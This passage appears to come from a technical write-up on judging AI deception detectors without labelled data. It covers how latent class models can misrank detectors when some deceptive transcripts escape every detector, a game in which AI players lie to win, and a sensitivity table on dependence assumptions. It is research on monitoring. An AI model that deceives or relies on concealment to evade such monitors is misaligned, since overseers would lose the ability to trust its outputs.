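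The model can also rank detectors correctly when its estimates are wrong. If the same 40% of deceptive cases are indistinguishable from honest ones for every detector, each detector's true J is exactly 0.6 times the model's estimate, so every estimate is too high but the order is right. The order can be wrong when one detector also catches these concealed cases. In the example, the probe has a true J of 0.65, compared with 0.51 for each of the first three detectors. The model estimates 0.62 for the probe and 0.85 for the others, so it ranks the best detector last.

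Smith and colleagues suggest another way to compare detectors without labelling each case. Two equally capable AI players compete in a game that rewards lying well, and only one of them gets a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so a higher win rate for the player who has it is evidence that it works. The detector might instead have learned something about the game, such as which role tends to lie, so they recommend testing it across related games. A ranking of detectors from such games could be compared with one from a latent class model.

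Finally, an investigator can refit the model under several assumptions about dependence and report how much the answers change. The table does this for the two detectors with a true correlation of 0.1 among honest transcripts, using the second population as before and keeping errors independent among deceptive ones:

| Assumed correlation among honest transcripts | Estimated deceptive transcripts per 100,000 | Estimated false positive rate |
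| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 258 | 0.87% |
| 0.05 | 184 | 0.93% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 1.08% |

Every row fits the data exactly. A correlation much above 0.15 is impossible, because it would require a negative number of deceptive transcripts. Within that limit, the developer learns the false positive rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point but cannot tell whether there are two deceptive transcripts or more than 250.
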